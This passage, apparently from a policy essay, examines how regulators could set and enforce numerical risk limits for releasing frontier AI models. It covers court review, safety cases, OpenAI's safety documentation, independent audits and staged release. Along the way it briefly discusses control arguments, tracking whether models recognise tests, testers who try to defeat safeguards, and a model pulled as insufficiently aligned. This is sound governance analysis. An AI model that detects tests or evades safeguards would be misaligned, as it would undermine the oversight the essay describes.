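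The agency's reasoning must still hold up in court. Mark and Scher cite a 1983 Supreme Court decision under which an agency acts arbitrarily if, for instance, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence. If an official approved the invented model by citing only the median, and never discussed the 1 in 20 chance of a risk above 1 in 1,000, a court could overturn the approval on that ground. The approval would be much more likely to stand if the official had discussed that chance.

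A binding limit gives judges more to check, especially if Congress drafts it badly. Suppose the statute requires "a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000" but doesn't specify the mean or the median. After *Loper Bright*, a judge could decide what "probability" means, and therefore whether this model is legal. Congress can avoid this by specifying which figure to use or by expressly leaving the choice to the agency.

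If the number is only guidance, like the NRC's safety goals, meeting or missing it doesn't determine whether the agency approves the release. A court could still overturn an approval if the agency departed from its own guidance without explaining why.

All three standards need clear authority from Congress. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency must point to clear authorization before it regulates a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency had such authority over general AI capabilities. Congress would have to make clear that the agency may block a model, but it could leave the agency to set the risk limit.

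Free-speech law could favor a published number. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. If a court treated a licensing system for models as a restraint on speech, the government might need to provide clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and judicial review, and to justify each refusal. "Adequate protection" alone would be hard to defend as a clear standard. A court could avoid these requirements by finding that safety tests regulate what a model does, regardless of the views it expresses.

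### Carrying the evidence in a safety case

A developer could present its evidence in a safety case, which British regulators already use for many dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The developer has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough, not just list the tests it ran or the good practices it followed.

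For the invented model, the main parts might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Paid access through the developer's own servers for 12 months, with filters on and the model's weights kept secret |
| Claim | The mean yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Argument | Few people attempt such attacks, the model seldom gives decisive help, safeguards stop most of those it could help, and most remaining attempts fail |
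| Evidence | Intelligence estimates, laboratory trials with novices, attempts to defeat the safeguards, expert judgement |
| Independent challenge | An outside team repeats key tests, looks for missing scenarios and checks whether failures are linked |

The assessors' mean of 2.6 in 10,000 contradicts the claim, so this safety case fails. The table helps the developer decide whether to narrow the scope, strengthen the safeguards, or collect better evidence for the weakest part of the argument.

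Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss four other kinds of argument developers can make: that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but it fails once a model can give an attacker decisive help. This developer has to rely on the second.

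The burden of proof could decide the outcome. Buhl and colleagues explain that reviewers of a safety case assume a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. There is a 35% chance that this model's risk is above the limit of 1 in 10,000, so a developer that had to prove with 95% confidence that the risk was within the limit would fail. If the government instead had to prove with 95% confidence that the risk was above the limit, it would also fail, and the model would go on sale. If a court applied the free-speech rules for licensing, the conflict over the burden of proof would become a serious legal problem.

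The developer should normally bear the burden, because it knows the model best and can pay for more tests. It also profits from the release, while other people bear most of the risk.

A safety case still doesn't set how much risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context, so somebody has to define "acceptably". Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that causes at least 1,000 deaths. A developer could choose a limit 1,000 times looser and write an equally well-organized safety case.

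Critics also say that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The NRC would have approved Davis-Besse as easily on a persuasive argument that omitted a scenario as it did on its own calculation, so having independent reviewers challenge a safety case matters at least as much as the document itself.

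### OpenAI's safety cases and independent audits

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their abilities grow.

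According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that developers track whether models recognize tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, monitor live, and keep records that nobody can alter. They don't cover the model's later use inside the company or its release to the public.

A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. If nobody answered a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

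Reviewing a training run before it continues partly answers Justice Douglas's objection to the Fermi reactor, since the company can still stop before it has spent all its money. An individual veto is also a stronger check than a majority vote. But every reviewer the report names works for the company that wants the model. If the hypothetical developer followed these guidelines, its own managers would choose the limit and decide whether to use the median or the mean.

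By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This allows people above the managers to challenge their decisions, but it isn't an outside audit.

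In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits by independent experts with access to the developer's staff and to confidential information, including model internals and training records. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

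So an official who receives an audited estimate for the invented model today can't be sure the developer hasn't hidden a bad result, and should allow for that doubt when setting the error factor. But even a basic audit could catch arithmetic mistakes, missing scenarios and tests that don't support the claim.

Auditors need protection from the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop developers from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

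They propose that an audit's findings expire automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold. The invented model's safety case might expire if the developer added a new tool, retrained the model or learned of a way to defeat the filters. Without such a condition, the developer could keep using an approval that no longer described its product.

### Setting and revising the published number

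If an open-ended standard comes with published guidance, someone has to choose that guidance. In September 2026, the commentator thezvi reported in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could develop tests quickly, because its members have the models and the engineers. But it would be a poor choice to decide how many deaths the public should risk, because its members would profit from a looser limit.

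OpenAI's later proposal for shared capability limits has a related problem. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes it, developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify the company's published figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

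A public regulator should therefore set the risk figure after open consultation and use industry bodies for technical advice. Congress could add a binding ceiling, such as a mean risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, like the upper limits the NRC's safety advisers proposed in 1980. The invented model's mean risk lies between the regulator's figure and this ceiling, so the official would have to use judgement.

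The regulator should revise the method of estimating risk more often than the numerical limit. A new way to defeat safeguards changes how risky a model is but not how much risk people should accept. The regulator might update the method every six months and reconsider the limit every three years, or after a serious incident. It would also have to say whether a stricter limit applies to models already on sale, a question the NRC's backfit rule addresses for reactors.

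Sometimes the uncertainty will be too wide for the number to help. If the invented model had an error factor of 100, its mean would be about 50 times its median. Nearly 90% of that mean would come from the worst 5% of possibilities, so it would mostly reflect the assessors' choice of curve.

The guidance should specify in advance a default for when the estimate is very uncertain. It could bar full release when the error factor is above, say, 30, and allow only uses with strong barriers that don't depend on the estimate, such as a closed network and a small group of vetted users. This default gives the developer a reason to collect evidence, whereas the developer would benefit from knowing less if the default were approval.

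### Releasing the model in stages

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that a government could require licenses at three stages: setting up the computing hardware, training the model and releasing it. He would also require developers to monitor models after release, because earlier tests will miss some problems. A regulator could divide the release into stages, each with more users than the last.

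Suppose the first stage gave access to only a tenth of the people who might use the invented model for an attack. If the risk fell in proportion, the mean would be 2.6 in 100,000, well below the published number, and the 95th percentile would equal that number. The official could approve this stage under the guidance without making an exception.

Attacks are so rare that the developer would learn almost nothing from a year without one, so it would have to learn from more common events, such as attempts to get past the safeguards. Suppose that uncertainty about the safeguards' failure rate has an error factor of 10 and accounts for most of the uncertainty about this model. If the first stage and further outside tests confirmed the assumed rate, the error factor for the whole estimate would fall from 20 to about 7. The mean for a full release would then fall to just under 1 in 10,000, while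 the median would stay the same.

If the safeguards failed twice as often as the assessors had assumed, the mean for a full release would be about 2 in 10,000. The model would stay at the first stage until the developer improved the safeguards.

This record has weaknesses because serious attackers are rare. Most of the attempts would come from less determined people, and vetted customers may include hardly any attackers. The regulator could ask skilled testers to try attacks through ordinary customer accounts without warning the developer, which would also check whether the monitoring works. The second stage might then admit a small sample of the general public.

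Staged release also works only if the developer can withdraw access. A company that runs the model on its own servers can do that within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The regulator should therefore treat publishing the weights as a full release. For other models, it should set the conditions for moving a model to a later or earlier stage before the first stage begins, because a developer with paying customers will resist any new condition that sends its model back.
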